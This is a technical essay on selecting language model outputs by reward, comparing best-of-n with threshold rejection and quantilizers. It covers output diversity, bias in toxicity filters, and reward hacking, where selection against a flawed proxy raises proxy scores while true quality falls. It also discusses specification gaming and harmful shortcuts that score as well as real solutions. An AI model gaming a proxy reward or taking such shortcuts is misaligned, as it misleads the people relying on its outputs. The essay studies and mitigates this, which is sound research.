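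In practice, a base model's outputs aren't equally likely, and filtering an uneven distribution can increase diversity. Suppose a model gives the same refusal 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of 40 equally likely useful answers. Two draws match 36% of the time, mostly because both are refusals. If the reward threshold excludes the refusal, two draws match 2.5% of the time, and entropy rises from 2.15 to 3.69 nats. Srivastava proves that keeping only the most probable tokens always raises the collision probability. A reward filter can lower it, because it may remove the most probable output.

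### Different words, same answer

Exact matches are a poor measure of variety in long answers because any one wording is extremely rare. Best-of-64 makes a given wording at most 64 times as likely, so two users would still almost never get identical text, though they might well get the same idea.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) defines diversity as the expected dissimilarity between two independent responses to the same prompt. If dissimilarity is 1 for any two different outputs and 0 for identical ones, diversity equals one minus the collision probability, which is the chance that the two responses are identical. A dissimilarity measure based on meaning would give two paraphrases a value near 0.

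Entropy doesn't measure how different a model's outputs are from each other. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) gives the example of a model that chooses between two near-synonyms with equal probability and then continues in almost the same way. The choice adds log 2 nats of entropy but hardly any difference that a reader would notice. In the paper's opposite example, one token has a 99% chance and another, which leads to wildly different text, has a 1% chance. The entropy is low, but the paper counts the diversity between samples as high because the rare sample is so unusual. The average difference between pairs of samples would still be low, since 98% of pairs begin with the same token.

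In 2025, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposed measuring semantic diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. If a filter uses the same threshold and 10% of draws pass, ten unfiltered draws contain one acceptable output on average, while ten filtered outputs are all acceptable. The filter therefore gives more acceptable variety for a fixed number of returned outputs, but it makes no difference for a fixed number of generated outputs, because it discards only outputs that the measure excludes. Best-of-n does worse for a fixed number of generated outputs, since it returns only one of the n even when several are acceptable.

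### Filters and text about particular groups

A scorer may give low scores to text in a dialect, or to any mention of a minority. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues estimated how much toxicity filters reduce a model's ability to produce Wikipedia sentences about six groups: male and female actors, and African, Asian, European and Hispanic Americans. For each filter, they calculated an upper bound on the added loss per token, where a higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the sentences. The unfiltered model's loss was about 3.41 for both groups of actors.

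| Filter | Lowest bound among the six groups | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, toxicity at most 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Threshold, toxicity at most 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Threshold, toxicity at most 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-4, least toxic of four | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Threshold, toxicity at most 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The uniform example predicts this pattern, with best-of-4 between a lenient threshold and a strict one. The evidence is weak, though, because the bounds depend on how Welbl and colleagues calculated them. Their threshold filter accepts a failing text with probability ε = 10⁻⁸, so each rejected sentence adds 18.4 nats. Choosing 10⁻⁴ would halve all the threshold figures, and those for the strictest threshold would then range from 0.11 to 0.15, much like best-of-4. The best-of-4 bound is too high by log 4 (1.386 nats) per sentence.

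Small figures in the table can also correspond to large effects. If the sentences averaged 30 tokens, a bound of 0.30 would mean that the filter rejected about half of them. At the 0.05 threshold, the bound is 0.05 for sentences about African Americans and 0.02 for those about Asian Americans. That difference is small compared with a loss of more than 3, but at the same average length the filter would reject about 8% of the first group and 3% of the second.

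Welbl and colleagues recommend treating a large increase in loss for one group as evidence of bias, but not treating a small increase as evidence of fairness, because even a classifier that flagged every text about female actors could pass this test.

They also had reason to think toxicity classifiers make mistakes of this kind. Perspective, the classifier they used to evaluate the filters, gave high scores to some harmless texts. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For a model trained on heavily filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and considered 32% false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

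Dialect also affected the scores. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in the dialect that the dataset associates with white Americans. If African-American English tweets made up 10% of a mix of the two, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reduce their share to 8.7%. When Welbl and colleagues used such tweets as prompts, the classifier labeled at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. Human raters gave the continuations similar average toxicity ratings, 0.11 and 0.10, although 100 samples per dialect are too few to rule out a modest difference.

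### Measured diversity under best-of-n

Published measurements of diversity under best-of-n mostly compare outputs for different prompts, which is the easier test to pass. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared single draws from that model with best-of-16, and with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on the same kind of reward. They used three measures:

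- the number of distinct short word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average difference in meaning, calculated from numerical representations of the texts
- how often sentences from different outputs contradict each other, as opposed to one implying the other

With one summary per post, best-of-16 was as diverse as single draws or slightly more diverse on the first two measures, and not meaningfully different on the third. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with best-of-64 and five sizes of OPT, another family of open models. Averaged over the three measures, best-of-64 scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower than single draws. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters.

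| Measure | Single draws | Best-of-64 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences, different posts | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction, different posts | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Word sequences, same post | 0.79 | not tabulated | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | not tabulated | 0.06 |
| Contradiction, same post | 0.06 | not tabulated | −1.54 |

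The last column shows that the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote almost the same summary every time it saw a given post, yet its summaries of different posts were as varied as those of the model it started from. A good diversity score across posts therefore can't show that best-of-64 preserves variety for each post.

Another reason to doubt that best-of-64 narrows as severely is that it can return one particular summary at least half the time only if the base model already writes that summary in at least 1.1% of draws. The base model's score of 0.79 for the same post suggests that it seldom repeats a summary word for word. Best-of-64 could still favour one theme or tone across many different wordings, and the measure of meaning for repeated summaries of one post could show whether it does.

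Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover diversity during reinforcement learning by raising the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, but outputs for the same post became less diverse. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee varied outputs, at least in trained models.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B with watermarks, statistical patterns that make generated text identifiable. The test measured diversity as the number of different words divided by the total number of words across a whole set of outputs. Changing from single draws to best-of-2 raised this ratio from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another. The paper argues that users experience variety across the whole set. That may be true of one person who asks many different questions, but not of many people who ask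 the same one. The test was also mild, since it used the smallest possible n. In addition, the ratio tends to rise when texts get shorter.

Botta and colleagues directly measured repetition on each prompt for filters that reject failing text. They completed each of 100 bracket sequences ten times and counted the distinct completions. The average was 5.84 for ordinary sampling, 5.52 for their method, which rejects and redraws recent tokens, and 5.47 for excluding the least likely tokens. The paper lists standard errors of about 3.3, but these are probably standard deviations, because a count between 1 and 10 over 100 prompts can't have a standard error above 0.45. The standard errors would then be about 0.3, and the differences could be chance. The result is also weak evidence about exact threshold rejection, because their method distorts the conditional distribution.

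### When narrowing is a loss

Selection is meant to remove some diversity. If a maths problem has only one answer, a varied set of wrong answers is not useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that quality control also explains much of the loss of diversity when developers train models to be helpful.

One study sampled five answers to each of 434 questions on disputed topics from Llama 2 7B, before and after its chat training. The average overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5. Part of the rise in overlap may come from length, since the average answer grew from 37 words to 412. The chat model also presented both sides more often, while the original model mostly answered yes or no. On a second set of open-ended questions, the original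 model's answers that contained information missing from the chat model's answers tended to be unhelpful.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) names the two kinds of variety involved. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers match the spread of views in some population. Under Overton pluralism, the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. In these terms, Lake and colleagues found that chat training replaced some distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism, by putting several views into one answer.

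That defence is weaker for selection, because neither rule can combine several answers into one. They can only favour answers that already cover both sides. If the base model writes such an answer 5% of the time, best-of-4 can return one at most 19% of the time. Otherwise, the user sees only one side. A lenient threshold roughly preserves the base model's spread of views, which helps only if that spread matches the population's well.

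A reward model trained on human preferences adds a bias towards the majority view. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree, reinforcement learning from their feedback greatly over-represents the more popular view. Best-of-n can do the same. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model gives each half the time. A reward model fitted to these preferences scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The exponential tilt then returns A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Best-of-4 returns A 94% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. Threshold sampling returns both answers equally often if both pass, and only A if the threshold lies between their scores.

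Narrowing also matters when someone wants many attempts at a hard problem. Suppose that only the rarer of the two styles solves the problem, but the scorer always ranks it slightly lower. Ten single draws include a solution 65% of the time. Ten best-of-4 outputs include one only 0.1% of the time, even though the 40 draws behind them contain at least one solution 98.5% of the time.

Selection depends on varied candidates. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) proves, under assumptions about how prompts or other settings change a model's attempts, that more varied candidates leave fewer problems unsolved as n grows. For example, if a single draw solves 20% of problems on average, and every draw has an independent 20% chance on each problem, ten draws all fail on about 11% of problems. In the extreme case where the model always solves the same fifth of the problems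 and never solves the others, the average is still 20%, but ten draws all fail on 80%.

For this reason, a model that gives better single answers can be a worse source of candidates. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that the usual reasoning training reliably raises the chance that one attempt is correct, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, tends to drop early in fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, raise the same concern about methods that rely on repeated sampling. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be preferable to reinforcement learning when the model's outputs will go through rejection sampling.

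The remaining objection is that many people using the same model may get similar answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) summarises studies in which people who used language models for ideas produced more similar ideas than others did, and in which separately trained models gave similar responses to open-ended questions. Those studies examined trained models rather than either selection rule, but selection can also reduce variety across users. If ten people ask the question with two styles of answer, the chance that at least one of them sees the rarer style is 65% with single draws, 34% with best-of-4 in the milder case above, and 0.1% with best-of-4 if that style always scores lower. Each person may still have received a slightly better answer and have no reason to complain.

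Dhingra holds that the value of variation depends on the task. A single request can call for both consistency and variety. For a question about managing severe chronic pain, Dhingra wants the model to be consistent about safe dosages and verified facts but to offer a range of treatments. A threshold on safety and accuracy fits that request better than picking the highest-scoring answer, unless the threshold is so high that only one kind of treatment passes.

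A reward that scores one output at a time can't measure variety across users, because it doesn't depend on what other users have received. Rounding the scores can partly preserve variety. If the two styles differ by 0.01 in reward and the scorer rounds to the nearest 0.1, most of those differences become ties. Best-of-4 with random tie-breaking then returns the styles in proportions close to 90/10, because it treats nearly equal outputs much as a threshold would.

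## What happens when the reward is wrong

So far we have mostly compared the two rules as if the reward were accurate. In practice, both rules select by a proxy reward that gives some bad outputs high scores, so selection makes those outputs more common.

Suppose that one base-model output in 1,000 is a confident wrong answer that the scorer ranks above everything else. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever at least one of its n draws is one. If e is the base probability of these errors, the chance of that is

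$$1-(1-e)^n\le ne$$

A threshold that keeps the top fraction q of outputs returns an error with probability e/q, as long as e is at most q. If e = 0.001, a threshold that keeps the top tenth returns an error 1% of the time. Allowing 1,000 draws instead of ten makes it more likely that an output passes, but the error rate stays at 1%. With the same e, the error rate of best-of-n rises with n, from 1% at n = 10 to 6.2% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000.

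Threshold sampling is no safer than best-of-n when both use the same number of draws on average. A threshold that keeps the top 1/64 of outputs needs 64 draws on average and returns errors 6.4% of the time, slightly more often than best-of-64. Its advantage is that extra draws don't make the selection stronger, whereas in best-of-n, n sets both the number of draws and the strength of the selection.

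The effect of the errors also depends on where they rank. If they rank just above 0.9, the cutoff for the top tenth, the threshold still makes them ten times as common, while best-of-64 makes them about one-twelfth as common because the best of 64 samples usually ranks higher.

### More draws, worse outputs

To see the effect on quality, suppose that an output's true reward equals its rank on the proxy, except that the top 0.1% of outputs are worthless. The average true reward is then

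$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \frac{n}{n+1}(1-e)^{n+1}\qquad\text{threshold}:\ 1-\frac{q}{2}-\frac{e(2-e)}{2q}$$

with e = 0.001. The table compares the rules at the same average number of draws.

| n, or 1/q | Best-of-n | Threshold that keeps the top fraction q |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.796 | 0.871 |
| 16 | 0.925 | 0.953 |
| 64 | 0.923 | 0.928 |
| 256 | 0.770 | 0.742 |
| 1,000 | 0.367 | 0 |

Under both rules, as selection gets stricter, the average proxy reward keeps rising while the average true reward rises and then falls. This fall in true reward as proxy reward rises is called reward hacking. Average true reward peaks at 0.938 for best-of-n, with n = 31, and at 0.955 for the threshold, with q = 0.045, which takes 22 draws on average. The threshold's peak is higher because it gives the worthless top outputs no more weight than the good ones just below them. But too strict a threshold is worse than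 too large an n, because a threshold that keeps only the top 0.1% returns only errors.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true quality of a language model's best-of-n outputs first improved and then dropped as n grew.

### Two verdicts on best-of-n

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, makes the best use of an imperfect reward. They ask how far it falls short of some better distribution π\*, given the size of the reward's errors.

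Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare a rule's average true reward with that of a comparison policy, π\*. The proxy's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over base-model outputs. C measures how far π\* is from the base model. It is the ratio of an output's probability under π\* to its probability under the base model, averaged over outputs from π\*. For example, if π\* is the base model conditioned on a correct answer and 5% of the base model's draws are correct, C is 20. They prove that when C is at least 16, for any rule that works by sampling and scoring outputs, there are cases where its average true reward is at least ε√C/4 below that of π\*.

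For best-of-n they prove that the shortfall is at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The part that shrinks with n is the cost of drawing too few outputs to match π\*. The part that grows is the cost of reward errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the selected outputs is at most ε times the root-mean-square density ratio, which for best-of-n is at most √n.

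Balancing the two parts leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where no choice of n does better. In those cases, cutting the reward model's error to an eighth cuts the shortfall of best-of-n only to a quarter of its previous size, while the shortfall of an ideal rule would fall to an eighth.

Their alternative penalises the chi-squared divergence from the base model instead of the KL divergence. The optimal density ratio is then

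$$w(y)=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

Like threshold rejection, this has a bar, λ, and never returns an output that scores below it. Above the bar, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the reward. The positive number β sets how cautious the method is. The method runs as follows:

1. Draw N outputs, score them, and find the λ at which the average of w over those outputs is 1.
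2. Go through a batch of N draws in order, and accept each with a probability proportional to w.
3. Return the first accepted output, or one spare draw if the whole batch fails.

For the eight draws in the first section, with β = 0.1, the bar is 0.585. The outputs that score 0.93, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66 have estimated density ratios of 3.45, 2.25, 1.55 and 0.75, and the other four have ratios of zero.

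With the right β, this method's shortfall matches the ideal rate, ε√C, for every sufficiently large N. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but they note that if its performance starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as N grows, though not below that level. The right β depends on ε and C, which nobody knows exactly in practice.

Sriraman and Block reach a kinder verdict on best-of-n by judging it on win rate. Their measure of reward error, written ε_pw here, is the rate of pairwise disagreement between proxy and true reward mentioned earlier. In place of C they use the excess mass

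$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*)=\sum_y\max\big(0,\ \pi^*(y)-M\pi(y)\big)$$

which is the part of π\* that no rule can reproduce if it makes outputs at most M times likelier than the base model does. They prove that best-of-n falls short of the win rate of π\* by at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}+\mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

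The factor n in front of the error is the same limit as before, since best-of-n can make a misjudged output at most n times as common. Every rule provably has cases where its shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M·ε_pw + 𝓔_M(π\*). Best-of-n with the right n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorems are consistent because rare outputs can change average reward a lot while barely changing win rate. Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a true reward of 100 and every other output has a reward between 0 and 1. Compared with a rule that always returns the rare output, a rule that returns it half the time, and otherwise returns one at rank 0.99, has an average reward about 50 points lower but a win rate only half a percentage point lower. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier worst cases rely on rare outputs with a high reward.

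Either measure of reward error can be small when the other is not. As noted earlier, rescaling the scores changes only the squared error. Conversely, suppose that half of all outputs are excellent and the rest have almost identical rewards. Adding noise slightly larger than the gaps between those rewards barely changes the squared error, but it scrambles their order, so the proxy misjudges at least one pair of outputs in 16.

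Which result matters more depends on the use. Win rate seems the better measure for chat answers, where the evidence about quality consists of comparisons. Average reward is more suitable when a rare output can be far more valuable, or far more harmful, than the rest. Both results describe worst cases. If the proxy misjudges a quarter of pairs, M·ε_pw reaches 1 at M = 4, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for best-of-4, even if it works well.

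### A version that more draws can't harm

Neither verdict removes the danger of a large n. Sriraman and Block therefore look for a rule that doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows. They choose the distribution P that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}]-R_{\max}\,\mathcal{E}_M(P)$$

and prove that it is exactly the base model conditioned on the top 1/M of proxy rewards. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, or threshold rejection with the bar at a quantile.

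The result holds because the penalty at least cancels any gain from raising an output above M times its base probability. Each unit of probability moved above that cap adds at most R_max to the average reward and incurs a penalty of R_max. Among distributions whose density ratio stays within the cap, the threshold has the highest average reward.

To sample from this distribution without knowing the quantile, Sriraman and Block use a simple procedure:

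1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Return a random one of the top N/M, rounding N/M up to a whole number.

When N is larger than M, the procedure picks at random from the top N/M of the N draws. When N is at most M, it is ordinary best-of-N. With M = 16, it returns the best of 16 draws, one of the top 4 of 64, or one of the top 64 of 1,024. For any N, it makes no output more than M times as likely as it was under the original model, so the limit on errors stays at M·e as N grows.

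Sriraman and Block state that the total variation distance between this procedure and the exact threshold is at most 1/N. That can't be right when N = M, because the best of N draws falls below the top 1/N about 37% of the time. With M = 16, a random one of the top 4 out of 64 falls below the top 1/16 about 19% of the time, and with 1,024 draws the figure is about 5%. Their guarantee survives, though, since it needs only the average proxy rank to be within 1/N of the exact threshold's, and it is. The shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

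$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*)+M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

so additional draws can only improve the bound. Sriraman and Block also construct cases where the chi-squared method, even with its best β, loses any chosen number of times more win rate than the threshold with its best M. Still, they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when nobody needs a guarantee for large N, because M takes as much tuning as n. They report no experiments.

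### Accuracy on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested their chi-squared method on GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 short school math word problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and scored them with several reward models. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with single draws for the smallest reward model, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), and for ARMO-RM, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter model.

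| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-8192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-8192 did worse than not selecting at all. With the strong one, it did at least as well as the chi-squared method, and clearly better for Mistral-7B. The comparison gives the chi-squared method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192. Many of the differences on their other tasks are within the margin of error. They suspect this is because answers are simply right or wrong, and under their theory, best-of-n with a suitable n is close to optimal in that case.

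Another approach is to keep the selection rule but lower the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The prediction tends to be poor on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's reward and return the answer with the highest corrected score.

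The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and up to 512 draws per problem. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, test whether it transfers. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
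| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The correction removed most, but not all, of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improves monotonically with n, but in their results it falls by 1.5 points from its peak. They also seem to have calculated their headline gain of 15.5% by comparing the corrected method's peak with the plain method's accuracy at 512 draws. At 512 draws for both, the gain is 13.4%.

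On the harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. This result is better evidence of the reward model's weakness there than of anything about the correction. Yu and colleagues also describe a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the corrected score ranked 996th. The answer ignored the required format, so part of the improvement may come from rejecting badly formatted answers, which a simple format check could also do.

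### Finding the right n

If the reward model can't be fixed, users can at least try to stop before quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a method called HedgeTune for this. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, where the true scores might come from an expensive judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores into ranks and looks for the n at which the average true reward stops rising:

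$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

Here r_t(u) is the true reward at proxy rank u. The equation holds when true reward and log u are uncorrelated among the outputs that best-of-n returns. In the example where the top 0.1% is worthless, the solution is n = 31.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. The paper calls this the inevitability of reward hacking, although the theorem also allows the average true reward to keep rising or to fall from the start. The paper states the theorem for any bounded true reward, but a counterexample contradicts it. Suppose outputs are good if their proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output 49% of the time for n = 1, 92% for n = 8, 6% for n = 500 and almost always for n = 100,000. A search for a single turning point could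 therefore stop at the wrong one. The theorem holds when true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises.

The same paper tests whether tuning the temperature helps. In one experiment, a small model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. When the proxy was wrong for only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50.

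Another experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and small proxy models were trained on its preferences, some with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning n reached the highest true reward in cases where it rose and then fell as n increased, but when the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

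Best-of-Poisson, the paper's near-optimal variant, has the same weakness as best-of-n. The number of candidates is 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, so the density ratio at rank u is

$$w(u)=(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

The highest value is 1 + μ, which is also the average number of draws. In the experiments, true reward fell at high μ, much as it did at high n for best-of-n.

HedgeTune needs true scores for every output in its calibration set. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use only one observed reward per prompt, such as a user's reaction to the answer they received. They draw fresh outputs to estimate that answer's rank, then multiply its observed reward by its density ratio under best-of-n. The average of these products over prompts estimates the reward that best-of-n would get. To reduce the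 noise, they predict rewards with a separate model and use the weighted observations only to correct the predictions.

The cautious rule computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw for each candidate n. It picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. As the log grows, the chance that the chosen n is worse than a single draw falls to at most a level set in advance, such as 5%.

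Schweisthal and colleagues used 512 stored answers for each of 1,319 GSM8K problems, with three base models and two reward models. At n = 256, weighting alone gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as theirs. For Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST reward model, always using n = 256 often did worse than drawing a single answer, and the cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimated reward.

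Best-of-n remains hard to evaluate for large n because few logged answers rank high enough to be informative. Weighting 1,319 logged answers to evaluate best-of-256 gives about as much information as ten unweighted answers. One could also use the same log to calibrate a threshold, by averaging the rewards of the answers that clear it. A threshold that keeps the top 1/16 would leave about 82 answers.

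### An imperfect verifier for a robot

Reward errors can also affect physical safety. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-n to choose movements for a simulated robot arm. At each step, a model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier's simulation, either 10 cm of noise in object positions or an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly.

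Khattar and colleagues ran 60 tasks ten times each. Averaged over all the tasks and the three kinds of error, more candidates helped slightly. The share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, and safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate verifier would have brought the figures to 49.8% and 4.5%. Some groups of tasks had worse results with more candidates. In the hardest tasks that involved human safety, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. These results are illustrations rather than typical results, because the researchers picked the groups that showed this decline and each percentage comes from only 50 runs.

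Khattar and colleagues also tested a safety threshold. They kept only the movements that the verifier predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the best progress score. On the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements selected rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates passed the threshold, since the researchers left those out of the count. Even so, a safety threshold gives only limited protection if best-of-n then picks among the movements that pass. The study didn't test choosing at random among them, which would keep the share of unsafe selections constant as the number of candidates grows but would give up the gain in progress.

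It did test soft best-of-n. With 75 candidates and the over-responsive arm, the best setting for safe completion raised the safe completion rate from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered the violation rate from 9.5% to 7.2%. The improvement was much smaller with noisy object positions, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

### The case against thresholds

These results support using a fixed threshold when the top of the reward scale is unreliable. When it is reliable, a fixed threshold discards useful information, because a filter that keeps the top 1/16 of outputs returns one at rank 0.94 as often as one at rank 0.999, however many draws the compute budget allows. This can reduce the improvement, as it did by about ten points for the more cautious method on Mistral-7B with the stronger reward model.

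In the example with the worthless top 0.1%, the best quantile q is close to √(2e), so choosing it requires an estimate of how common the errors are. Choosing n requires the same estimate. The threshold's advantage is that someone who later buys more computing power doesn't have to choose a new q.

The limit is also relative to the base model, so it offers little protection if errors are already common. Keeping the top tenth of outputs can raise the share of high-scoring errors from 2% to 20%, or from 10% to 100%.

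A more basic objection is that a quantilizer still optimizes, only by a limited amount. Keeping the top fraction q applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for the top tenth and 20 bits for the top millionth. Suppose a useful solution to a hard problem appears once in a million draws, and a harmful shortcut that scores equally well appears once in 10,000. Any threshold that accepts the solution also accepts the shortcut, and the filter then returns the shortcut 100 times as often. Changing q doesn't help, because a threshold doesn't change the relative probabilities of the outputs that pass it.

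I find no way around this for tasks that need such rare outputs.

Best-of-n has the same problem, though, and its selection gets stronger with every extra draw. The limit on a quantilizer is most useful for tasks that need only a modest improvement on ordinary outputs. If one draw in ten is good enough, 3.3 bits of selection are sufficient, and a shortcut that appears once in a million draws will appear in at most one in 100,000 selected outputs.

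Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which kinds of reward error a quantilizer can handle. Carey splits true performance into the stated reward U and an unstated part I, and assumes that I averages at least −k over the base distribution, which consists of human demonstrations. The best strategy depends on how wrong the stated reward can be in each direction:

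- If it can overrate actions without limit but never underrates them, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its performance is at least its average stated reward minus k/q.
- If it can underrate actions without limit but overrates them by at most a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the stated reward or imitating the demonstrations.
- If both kinds of error are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

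The last result holds because a filter can remove something valuable. Suppose the actions below the bar have a huge unstated benefit and those above it an equally huge unstated cost. The demonstrations contain both, so on average they look fine, but the quantilizer keeps only the costly ones. For a chat model, this would mean the scorer badly underrates some unusually good answers.

Even in the favourable case, the guarantee can be too weak to justify filtering. Imitation guarantees its average stated reward minus k, so filtering has a better guarantee only if it raises the average stated reward by more than k/q − k. If stated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, keeping the top tenth raises the average by 0.45. That is more than the 0.09 required when k = 0.01, but less than the 0.9 required when k = 0.1, where imitation has the better guarantee.

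Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed stated rewards. In Hopper, for instance, a one-legged robot should move forward, but the stated reward measures how far it leans. On all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the stated reward did so but performed badly at the real task. Quantilizers, which Carey trained on only the highest-scoring demonstrations, did better than these systems on all three.

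The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better than imitation, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. Video Pinball was also the only one of the three tasks with a theoretical guarantee.

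A shortage of data may be one reason. The guarantee applies to the exact top fraction of the base distribution, which a trained model only approximates. The top tenth of the 380 Video Pinball demonstrations is just 38 games. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the successful Hopper quantilizer also learned from about 38 demonstrations.

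## Training a model to imitate the filtered distribution

Threshold rejection needs 1/p draws on average for every answer, however often similar prompts come up. Distillation moves that cost to training, by producing a model whose single draws resemble the filter's output. The simplest method is to fine-tune on accepted samples:

1. Draw outputs from the base model for many prompts.
2. Discard every output below the bar.
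3. Train a copy of the model to give the remaining outputs a higher log probability.

Write π_θ for the trained model. With unlimited samples, step 3 maximises the average log probability of outputs from the filtered distribution π_acc, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{acc}}}[\log\pi_\theta(y)]=-H(\pi_{\text{acc}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{acc}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

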